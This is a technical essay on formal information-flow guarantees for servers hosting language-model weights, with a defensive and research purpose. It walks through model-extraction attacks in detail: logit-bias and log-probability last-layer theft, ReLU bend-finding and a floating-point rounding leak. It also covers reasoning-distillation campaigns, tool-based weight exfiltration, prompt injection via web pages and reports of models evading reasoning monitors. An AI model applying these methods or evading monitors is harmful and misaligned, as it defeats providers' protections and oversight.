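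The game becomes usable if the referee disqualifies the attacker whenever $F$ gives different answers for the two models on any query the attacker makes. The attacker can then win only by noticing a difference that $F$ does not account for. This is delimited release again, except that it rules out only the differences an efficient attacker could detect, not all differences.

### A policy for a chat interface

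The definitions all depend on $F$, so the owner has to decide what $F$ contains. The following policy is for an imaginary company that sells access to a chat model. Anyone can open an ordinary account. Approved customers are organisations that have signed a contract and had their identity checked by the company.

| Item | Ordinary client | Approved customer | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
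| Sampled tokens | Own answers | Own answers | Content filter |
| Log-probabilities | No | Chosen token only, two decimal places | No |
| Logit bias | Bans on up to 20 tokens | Same, but not together with log-probabilities | No |
| Embeddings | From a separate model | From a separate model | No |
| Protected reasoning | No | No | Safety monitors |
| Token counts | Answer exactly, reasoning rounded up to the next 100 | Same | Billing system |
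| Error messages | Fixed list of codes | Same | Same codes |
| Fine-tuning | No | May query its own tuned model | Training system |

The sampled tokens are the answer to the client's prompt. The content filter checks them before they go to the client. $F$ has to include the filter's decision, because that decision affects what the client gets.

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. Some customers need it to judge how confident the model is, but it reveals more than the text alone. The rounding belongs in $F$ because if the policy left the number of digits open, dishonest software could hide data in the digits nobody checks.

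Logit bias is a control that lets the client add a number to a token's logit before sampling, which makes the token more or less likely. The policy lets clients use it only to ban tokens, and never in the same request as log-probabilities, because researchers have combined the two to recover part of a model. The request shows whether the client asked for both, so $F$ can enforce this restriction by returning an error code. A rule that each account may use only one of the two features over its lifetime would be harder to write. Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge that delimited release cannot express "either of these secrets but not both". To enforce such a rule, $F$ would need the account's history as an input.

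An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Customers use embeddings for tasks such as search. If the embeddings came from the chat model, clients would receive a long list of that model's internal values for every prompt. The company therefore uses a separate, cheaper model to produce embeddings, and that model's weights need their own policy.

Protected reasoning is text that some models write before their answer and the provider withholds from users. Here it goes only to safety monitors, a small group that checks it for signs of misuse. $F$ computes the reasoning internally and leaves it out of the client's reply, but the answer still depends on it. If a client gets the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, the server has still followed the policy, because the text leaves as ordinary sampled tokens. Preventing this requires changing the model or the filter, which changes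 $F$.

Token counts depend on the weights, but customers need them to check their bills. Rounding the number of reasoning tokens up to the next 100 reveals less about the hidden reasoning but slightly raises bills.

Most error codes, such as the one for a prompt that is too long, depend only on the request, so the server can meet plain noninterference for them. A refusal by the content filter depends on the answer, so it belongs in $F$. So does a failure that occurs only with certain weights, such as a number growing too large during the computation. If the specification let the server report an internal error at any time, malicious software could send data through the choice between an error and an answer.

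Fine-tuning means training the model further on a customer's own examples. The customer never gets the new weights, $\theta'$, and may only query the tuned model. Progress reports during training can leak as well, so the policy limits them to "finished" or "failed". Since $\theta'$ depends on both the original weights and the customer's examples $D$, the permitted output is

$$F\big(\mathrm{Train}(\theta, D),\ x,\ r\big).$$

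Each new set of fine-tuning examples gives the customer a new function of $\theta$ to query. Fine-tuning also breaks the rule that nothing writes to the weights after loading, unless the server trains a separate copy. Fine-tuning is the hardest item in the table to justify, and a cautious owner would leave it out.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A server can follow such a policy exactly and still reveal its weights. The table for version B gives a small example. Every reply was the sign that the policy permits, but after five replies $(3, -2)$ was the only pair of weights still possible.

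If the policy permits $F$ on every prompt, a client can in principle keep querying until only weights with identical behaviour remain possible. The guarantee is then only that the client cannot tell those weights apart. This hides nothing about the weights in version A, and only their overall scale in version B when their size is not limited.

Sabelfeld and Sands describe an extreme case, a policy that lets anyone test whether a secret equals a chosen value. Someone who tries enough values will find the secret, so a definition that considers only what a client could eventually learn treats this policy like one that publishes the secret. The two policies differ greatly in practice because guessing a long secret would take far too many attempts. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a definition that separates them, but find that it lacks a clear account of what it guarantees.

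The ideal box has the same limitation, since it takes $F$ as given. Jain and colleagues encounter this limitation when they ask whether it is safe to give the untrusted machine its share of the weights. They call a split safe if an attacker with that share and query access could build roughly as good a copy from queries alone, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model. They also cite an attack that extracts certain neural networks from queries in polynomially many steps. If a model is vulnerable to such an attack, handing over all its weights would count as safe under this definition, even if copying the file took minutes and the queries took years.

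The owner therefore has to find out how much $F$ reveals, and over how many queries, before relying on a proof that the server reveals nothing else. If $F$ reveals too much, the owner can change the policy by removing outputs from $F$ or limiting how often a client may query the server.

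## What changes when the attacker writes the prompts?

Removing outputs from $F$ limits what a single answer can reveal, but the client still chooses which answers to request. The definitions so far hold for every list of queries but don't compare one list with another, so they don't show whether a clever client can learn more from the server than a passive one. Robust declassification makes that comparison. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced it for abstract machines that move from state to state. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) adapted it to programs, in a form that a compiler can check.

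### Two attacks, four runs

The 2006 paper gives every piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label specifies who may read the data, and the integrity label specifies who could have changed it. The attacker can change low-integrity data but not high-integrity data. The attacker may insert code into gaps in the program, as long as that code contains no declassification and uses only data the attacker may both read and write.

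Write $c[a]$ for the program $c$ with attack $a$ in its gaps, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be two starting memories that look the same to the attacker. The program is robust if, for all such memories and all attacks $a$ and $a'$:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{Obs}(M_1, c[a]) = \mathrm{Obs}(M_2, c[a]), \text{ then } \mathrm{Obs}(M_1, c[a']) = \mathrm{Obs}(M_2, c[a']).$$

In words, if one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack can either. The first attack counts only if the program finishes running with both secrets. Otherwise, an attacker who froze the program would learn nothing, and any attack that could tell the secrets apart would look like a violation.

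Here is a short program that fails. Suppose the toy server has a maintenance option:

```
if debug = 1 then reply := declassify(w1)
else reply := 0
```

The word `declassify` marks a deliberate release and has no other effect. Suppose also that the server reads `debug` from the client's request, and that the weights are either $(3, -2)$ or $(5, -2)$. The reply is 0 for both when `debug` is 0, but 3 for the first and 5 for the second when `debug` is 1, so the attack that sets `debug` to 1 distinguishes two secrets that the other attack could not.

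If only the owner can set `debug`, the program passes, even if the owner has left `debug` at 1 and the server sends $w_1$ to everybody. Robustness restricts who controls a release but does not limit how much the program releases, and Myers and colleagues present it as one useful check among several. It helps in practice because a reviewer only has to study what a robust program releases when the attacker does nothing.

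Their compiler check allows a line of code to declassify a value only if the attacker could not have influenced either the value or whether that line runs. The condition on the value matters because an attacker who can get a password checker to treat some other secret as the password can then use the checker to test guesses about that secret. Channel control alone does not stop this other form of laundering.

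### Why no public interface passes

For version B of the toy server, the attack is the client's input. The input $(0, 0)$ produces + for every pair of weights, so an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two models. Robustness then requires that no other input can be used to distinguish them either, which is plain noninterference. One such input is enough to make the requirement impossible for a useful server to meet. A language model's interface has one too, since a malformed request produces the same error code whatever the weights are.

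Myers and colleagues discuss a similar case, a shop that sells information. The buyer chooses one of two secrets and receives it. The program is not robust because the buyer's choice determines which secret it releases, but the seller doesn't mind which one the buyer picks.

To allow for this, they add an operation called endorsement, which marks a value from an untrusted source as one the program may rely on. They define qualified robustness, which treats each endorsed value as if it could be anything and compares the sets of behaviour that could result. The buyer's choice no longer counts as an attack, but any other influence on the release still does.

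Endorsement can also go wrong when the attacker decides whether it happens, so the compiler check rejects programs that allow this. Suppose a weight server endorses requests for log-probabilities from approved customers. If the server takes the customer's status from the request itself, anyone can obtain log-probabilities by writing "approved" in the request. The server has to take the status from the company's own records.

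Qualified robustness compares sets of possible behaviours, so it has the same weakness as possibilistic noninterference. For a weight server, it is safer to keep the endorsed prompt as an explicit input, like the seed.

### What the client may and may not choose

A public interface can meet a weaker demand. Let $q$ be the endorsed part of the client's requests, meaning the prompts, the permitted settings and the seeds. Let $a$ be everything else the client might do, such as adding unknown fields, making false claims about its account or opening many connections at once. The server should satisfy delimited release whatever $a$ is:

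$$\text{if } F(\theta_1, x_i, r_i) = F(\theta_2, x_i, r_i) \text{ for all } i, \text{ then } \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_1, q, a) = \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_2, q, a).$$

Let $P$ be the server's policy settings: the definition of $F$, the sampling rules, the seed policy, the account limits and the list of fields that each type of account receives. If $P_0$ is what the owner configured, the server should also satisfy

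$$P(q, a) = P_0 \quad \text{for all } q \text{ and } a.$$

This is noninterference in the opposite direction, where untrusted input must not affect trusted data. Myers and colleagues prove that programs that pass their check have this property even if they declassify, as long as they endorse nothing. A weight server does endorse the prompt, so its proof also has to show that the prompt goes into $F$ and never reaches the settings. A working server can fully meet this condition, because it can serve customers without letting them edit the policy.

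The condition still leaves the client some choices. If the policy lets clients pick a temperature between 0 and 1, the temperature is part of $x$. A policy may also let the client supply the seed, but if the server is set to draw its own seeds, the client must not be able to make it accept one.

Account limits take more care to specify. The number of queries used depends on the client, so it cannot belong to $P$. The specification must require the count to rise with every answered query and reset only on a calendar schedule. Even then, the limit applies per account, so a person with a thousand accounts has a thousand times the limit, and no proof about the server can rule that out.

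Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, restate robustness and related properties by comparing a real attacker with a weaker, imaginary one, much as the ideal box does. They show that, for programs that pass their compiler check, a weak attacker can do anything a strong attacker can, only by interacting with the program's declassifications and endorsements. The Rocq proof checker has verified these results, but they cover a small theoretical language that is far from a production server. A similar result for a weight server would let reviewers concentrate on the few places where the server accepts a prompt or releases an answer.

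### Accepting what the client cannot read

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a further danger in endorsement. In its example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but a badly designed system lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses both bids, then opens them, and Bob wins. Existing checks for robustness accept this program because the auctioneer endorses both bids before releasing either.

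Their remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids a program to endorse information that the information's supplier could not have seen. Transparent endorsement and robust declassification together make up nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from malleable encryption, which lets someone turn an encrypted message into an encryption of a related message without reading either message. Like robustness, the property compares four runs, with each of two secrets run under each of two attacks. Kanniwadi and Myers state more directly that an attacker who can alter data using secrets it cannot see should gain nothing over an attacker who cannot alter data that way.

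An ordinary prompt satisfies transparent endorsement because the client wrote it. Protected reasoning is different because the client sends it but didn't write it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the provider encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the client, which sends it back with each later request so that the provider doesn't have to store it.

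A server that treats the returned block like any other part of the prompt accepts text that the sender could not have read. Encryption alone doesn't establish that the block belongs to the current conversation and account, or that the model receiving it is allowed to read it, so the safe course is to verify all of this before accepting the block.

### A secret that the answer depends on

Even a server that handles these blocks correctly cannot guarantee that the reasoning stays hidden. The model first writes its reasoning, $h$, and then uses it to write the answer:

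$$h = G(\theta, x, r), \qquad \text{answer} = A(\theta, x, h, r).$$

A verifier can prove that $h$ reaches the client only through $A$, but $A$ is the model. Two different reasoning texts may produce the same short answer to one prompt, while another prompt may lead the model to repeat its reasoning and so reveal the difference. This violates robustness, and it can happen even if the server's code has no errors.

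Verifying the model would require a specification of what it must not say. Even writing that specification is hard, because a good answer to a mathematics question often repeats some of the reasoning that led to it. For now, "the model does not reveal its reasoning" is a claim about how often the model reveals it in tests.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* notes that a model's reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially useful for training a competing model. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed an organised attempt to collect such reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on 1 July at a low volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a relevant pattern from more than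 4,000 users. It later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

OpenAI reports that the operators relied on the models' ordinary interactions with users and did not break the company's encryption, enter a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. A proof that nobody could read the weight file or the stored reasoning would have remained true.

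How much the attackers obtained is unclear. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but offered no hard evidence (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The weakness itself is better established, because independent researchers had reported related flaws to OpenAI, which confirmed them.

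### Interface rules and learned defences

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since described their defences, which combine two kinds of protection, one of them enforced by ordinary code. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement of 20 November 2026, describes two such rules for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The interface ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message it was based on. Older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the new models' reasoning.

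Anthropic has adopted similar rules, according to *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report from KultureGeek. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August cannot change some parts of the earlier conversation. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning.

A verifier can prove rules such as "The server gives a block of reasoning to a model only if the block came from this conversation." This rule is a trace property, and a proof of it holds even for prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

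Other defences rely on training. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for their reasoning, and inspects both prompts and answers with classifiers, models that sort text into categories. Anthropic uses two classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts. A proof can establish that a classifier checks every answer and that the server withholds those the classifier rejects, but not that the classifier judges correctly. A client who finds a wording that the classifier misjudges can get an answer that should have been rejected, without the server violating the policy.

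Code can reliably block a banned account, but deciding which accounts to ban requires statistical judgement, based on signs such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. Anthropic's practice of charging for some blocked requests also combines reliable enforcement by code with statistical judgement.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to what they encountered. It reports that their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier prompt was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated ones. According to IT之家, the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and the results combine six attacking models.

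These are large improvements, but they come from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI also changed the model, its training, the classifiers and the interface rules at once, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. A success rate of 0.2% also isn't negligible at scale. At that rate, 32 of 16,000 real requests would get through, although a success in the test may not correspond to a single request.

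A server could discard all reasoning as soon as the answer is complete. Later answers could then depend on that reasoning only through text the client had already seen, and a verifier could prove this. But the model would then lose its working notes between the steps of a long task. This rule can't protect reasoning for the current request, because the answer has to depend on it, so its protection depends on the learned defences.

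On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed, on "early evidence", that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. This figure comes from real traffic, which makes it more relevant in one respect than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so some of the fall may come from attackers learning to avoid its classifiers. KultureGeek stresses that no independent audit has confirmed the figures and that the fall does not rule out a move to other providers. Reports in October suggested such a move towards OpenAI, though IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes them as unverified.

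Anthropic also gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean blocking up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. An interface rule instead breaks any customer software that depended on what the rule forbids.

Learned defences also need fresh testing whenever the model changes. According to OpenAI's report on its new models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted the models' refusals after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that the models had become easier to persuade to break their rules. A proof of an interface rule still holds when the model changes, as long as the code and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

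### When the model can open files

Many models can now use tools. The model writes a command, separate software runs it, and the result goes back into the prompt. If this software runs on the weight server and has permission to open the weight file, a client could ask the model to read part of the file and include it in the answer.

The definitions from the previous section might not rule this out. If $F$ means "whatever text the model produces, with its tools", then for some prompts the value of $F$ is a piece of the weight file. The server releases exactly $F$, so it satisfies delimited release and matches the ideal box.

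The specification therefore has to restrict the tools separately. Let $T(\theta, c)$ be everything that the tools return after a sequence of commands $c$. The requirement is

$$T(\theta_1, c) = T(\theta_2, c) \quad \text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2 \text{ and } c.$$

The model's weights may influence which commands it writes, but the result of a given command must not depend on them. This is plain noninterference, and tools lose no functionality by meeting it, because they don't need the weights to search the web or run a customer's code. The simplest way to achieve it is to run tools on a separate machine with no access to the weight store, the memory of the inference program or the keys that decrypt the weights. The results then enter $F$ as part of the prompt. They are untrusted too, since anyone who writes a web page that the model reads can include instructions in the page, even without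 an account.

Training the model never to open its weight file, or monitoring its reasoning for signs that it intends to, is not enough. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra is "less likely" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, but this compares test results and doesn't guarantee how Astra will respond to the next prompt. The overview also reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitors in some tests, according to the report that thezvi quotes.

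Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists encrypted model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tighter access controls among OpenAI's safeguards. But encryption does not help if a tool can get the inference program to decrypt the file.

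## How much of the weights can be computed from permitted outputs?

A client can get both weights out of version A of the toy server with two queries. Sending $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ returns 4 and 1, which gives two equations:

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 4, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The only solution is $(3, -2)$. Version B requires more queries. Each well-chosen query halves the range of possible directions, so after 20 queries the client knows the direction of $(w_1, w_2)$ to within 0.0004 degrees. Only the overall scale of the weights stays hidden, however many queries the client makes.

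Tramèr and colleagues used equation solving against commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). One of their targets, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum like version A's, then uses a fixed curve to convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. The client can reverse this conversion to recover the weighted sum. For example, a probability of 0.982 gives a sum of $\ln(0.982/0.018) \approx 4$. The client can then solve linear equations for the weights, as with version A.

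In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply the same trick to a small piece of a language model, a single attention head, which sets how much each earlier token counts. The head has a $d \times d$ matrix of weights and a separate list of $d$ weights. If the input has only one token, that token gets all the attention, so $d$ such queries reveal the list. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to the logistic function, and each answer gives a linear equation in the entries of the matrix. Another $d^2$ queries reveal the matrix, for a total of 4,160 queries when $d = 64$. But the client in this setting can enter any numbers in place of tokens and see exact numerical outputs, and a chat interface allows neither.

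Real models have many attention heads per layer, so different weights can produce exactly the same function, and no client can determine the original weights from the outputs. But *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives conditions under which a client can build a functionally equivalent copy of a one-layer model.

### Finding the bends in a small network

Most research on exact extraction concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a network contains the neuron $\max(0,\ 3x_1 - 2x_2)$ and the client sees the network's raw score. With $x_2$ fixed at 3, the neuron outputs zero until $x_1$ reaches 2, then its output rises by 3 for each unit of $x_1$. A graph of the score against $x_1$ therefore bends at $x_1 = 2$.

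Every other neuron contributes a straight line there, unless it bends at the same place. When the client subtracts the slopes on the two sides of the bend, everything cancels except this neuron's contribution, and the slope differences in the $x_1$ and $x_2$ directions are in the ratio 3 to −2. The client now knows the neuron's weights up to a common factor, which may be negative because the client doesn't yet know on which side the neuron is active. After working this out for every neuron in the first layer, the client can calculate what that layer passes on and attack the next layer in the same way.

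No query can determine the scale of a neuron's weights, because doubling all the weights into the neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, so queries can't determine their order either. If the client sees only the winning label, queries also can't determine the overall scale of the final scores, because multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes the winner.

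A client that sees only labels cannot measure slopes, but it can find the boundary between two labels by adjusting an input until the label changes. This boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes how an attacker collects many such bends, groups them by neuron and computes each neuron's weights up to a factor.

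Finding the sign of that factor used to take the most work. The earlier method followed the boundary in both directions from a bend, measured how soon a neuron in a later layer switched, and combined the results from 100 to 1,000 bends. Ito and colleagues instead compare the boundary's directions on either side of bends the attacker has already found, which usually takes no further queries. With 50 bends per neuron, they got 506 of 510 signs right in a network trained to recognize handwritten digits.

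All these attacks rely on demanding assumptions. Ito and colleagues list four standard ones: the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and gets outputs computed at high precision, and the target is a fully connected ReLU network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture.

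The published results are smaller than their headline figures suggest. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that its label-only attack takes several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) objects that this attack takes exponential time and had been demonstrated only on networks of up to four neurons. The second paper claims that its own attack extracted nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons. But Ito and colleagues point out that, for trained networks, this second attack's sign-finding step read the network's internal values, which a real client cannot see.

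Ito and colleagues believe they are the first to extract trained deep networks from start to finish using only labels. Their networks have four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agree with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. If the inputs are the usual 784-pixel images, these networks have about 14,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is roughly 70 million times larger.

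Researchers continue to make progress on other designs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes tests on LeNet-5, a small image classifier that isn't fully connected. But according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the efficient attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and don't apply to larger image classifiers that compute in 16 bits.

Language models are even harder to extract. Their inputs are tokens, so a client cannot change an input by a tiny amount to look for a bend in the output. They also use operations besides ReLU, compute at low precision, and are far larger than any network extracted this way.

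### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoid these obstacles by starting from the output end. The last layer of a language model is a matrix $W$ that turns $h$ internal numbers into $l$ logits, one for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W g(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of internal numbers that the rest of the model computes from the prompt $x$, and its length $h$ is the model's hidden width. The vocabulary size $l$ is usually much larger than $h$. In the first LLaMA models, for example, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192.

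Consider a tiny model with four tokens and a width of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Internal numbers (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| first | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, 2, 3, 0)$ |
| second | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1, 4, 5)$ |
| third | $(2, -1)$ | $(2, -1, 1, 5)$ |

The client sees only the last column, where the third row of logits equals the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows, because all four logits depend on only two internal numbers. The logits all lie on one plane through the origin in four-dimensional space, so the client concludes that the width is 2.

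With thousands of prompts, the client can count the independent rows by putting all the logits into one matrix and computing its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The number of nonzero singular values is the width. For the three prompts above, the values are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0, so the width is 2. Rounding in a real model turns the zeros into very small numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the sharpest drop between one singular value and the next.

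For five of six open models, this method found the width to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where it found 757 instead of 768. That model uses only 757 directions when run at its normal precision, so the attack had measured the width the model uses in practice.

The same calculation also yields the last layer itself, though only up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. Suppose the owner of the tiny model doubles the first column of $W$ and changes the earlier layers so that the first internal number is half as large. Every logit stays the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix $S$,

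$$W g(x) = (W S)\,(S^{-1} g(x)),$$

so the logits alone don't determine whether the last layer is $W$ or $WS$. Carlini and colleagues prove that no client can recover $W$ exactly in standard language-model designs. The normalisation steps in these designs limit $S$ to rotations and reflections, but the researchers have no efficient method of using this to narrow down the answer.

The way companies store their models may also limit $S$. If each weight is stored in only four or eight bits, the true $W$ contains only a few distinct values, which rules out almost every other candidate $WS$. Finding the true $W$ is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases, but some cases may be easy.

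Carlini and colleagues don't state what share of a model they recover, but we can estimate it from the LLaMA figures. The last layer has $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 131$ million weights in the 7-billion-parameter version, about 1.9% of the total, and 262 million in the 65-billion-parameter version, or 0.4%. The share tends to shrink as models grow because most of the added parameters go into the other layers.

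### From five log-probabilities to every logit

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and allowed a logit bias of up to 100. A client could add a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the most likely.

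Let $y_i$ be the log-probability of a boosted token and $y_R$ that of the original favourite. Both contain the same correction term from the softmax, which cancels in the difference:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Each query therefore reveals four logits relative to that of the most likely token. By repeating the query across the whole vocabulary, the client gets all the relative logits for one prompt. It does this for new prompts until their number exceeds the model's width.

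With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models in early 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
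| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

The error is the root mean square after choosing the unknown $h \times h$ matrix that fits best. In the tests on open models, randomly initialised weights had an error of about 0.02. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure, and deleted their collected data.

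Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. But they put the true width at 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty data can only push the count up. Their estimate is an educated guess, and OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width they found.

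They also show that a client who knows the space of possible outputs needs fewer calls to get each later output in full. In the tiny model, a client who knows the plane needs only the first two logits for a new prompt, because they determine the other two. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the calls needed for one complete output from about 20,000 to 800.

Finlayson and colleagues see no need for providers to change their interfaces, since knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better model and customers can use the output space to detect unannounced model updates. Carlini and colleagues also found no immediate practical harm, but worried that later attacks could extend theirs.

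### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now* that logit bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024. After that, users could no longer learn a token's log-probability by using logit bias to push it into the top five.

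A client could still measure the gaps between logits using only the model's choice of token. It would raise the bias on another token until that token just overtook the model's top choice, and the bias at that point would equal the gap between their logits. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needs 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, so for a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the total rises from about 100 million queries to 1.5 billion. Finlayson and colleagues assume a simpler method and estimate that mapping the output space would cost $16,384 instead of $410. A well-funded competitor could afford that, though a provider would have a good chance of noticing so many queries.

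Access narrowed further with later models. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes an OpenAI interface with logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

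Those models don't include the ones that reason before answering. A user's post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates this restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the resulting error message. OpenAI's help pages still describe logit bias, with its old range of −100 to 100, but several reasoning models appear to reject it too. OpenAI's technical reference says that available settings vary by model.

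### A leak in the rounding

Even the narrower interface can reveal more than its designers intended. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or, in exact arithmetic, which token ranks first after a bias is added, so a client should not be able to learn that number. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that a client can learn it because computers round the result when they add the bias to a logit.

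Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, so it can store 99.4 but rounds 100.4 to 100. One model gives two tokens the logits 90 and 88, and another gives them 89 and 87. The gaps are equal, so the probabilities are too. Now the client adds a bias of 10 to the first token and 12.4 to the second. In the first model, both totals are 100 after rounding, and the first token wins if ties go to it. In the second model, the totals are 99 and 99.4, so the second token wins. The client can tell the two models apart by seeing which token wins, which it couldn't do from the original probabilities.

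Chen and Gong used this effect to find the missing number for each prompt, and bias comparisons like those above to find the gaps. Using only the chosen tokens, they recovered the whole last layer (512 by 64 weights) of a model with about 260,000 parameters, up to an unknown $64 \times 64$ matrix. The smallest of their three runs took about 1.4 million token choices for 32,768 weights, nearly all for the gaps. They ran these tests on their own servers and didn't measure how common the flaw is in commercial services.

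Subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias solves this problem. Both models in the example then start from 0 and −2, so the client gets the same answer from each. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed all 2,578 differences that the attack had exploited and changed none of the choices under 9,216 random biases. The problem would not show up in a specification that defines $F$ in exact arithmetic, which is another reason to state the order of operations as well as the precision.

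### How far this is from a whole model

No published attack recovers a whole frontier model from its text outputs. The attacks on production models went no further than the last layer, and they needed log-probabilities and logit bias, not just text. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to get past that layer, because the layers before it are nonlinear. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers even one complete list of probabilities from an interface without logit bias.

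One known next step would be to use the normalisation just before the last layer, which confines a model's outputs to a curved surface within the space that Carlini and colleagues found. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports that the best known method of locating this surface needs a number of queries proportional to the cube of the model's width. That cube is about 69 billion for a width of 4,096.

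These figures are for known attacks, and nobody has proved that a more efficient one is impossible. Distillation doesn't need the weights, because it trains a new model on the original model's outputs.

### Narrowing the release function

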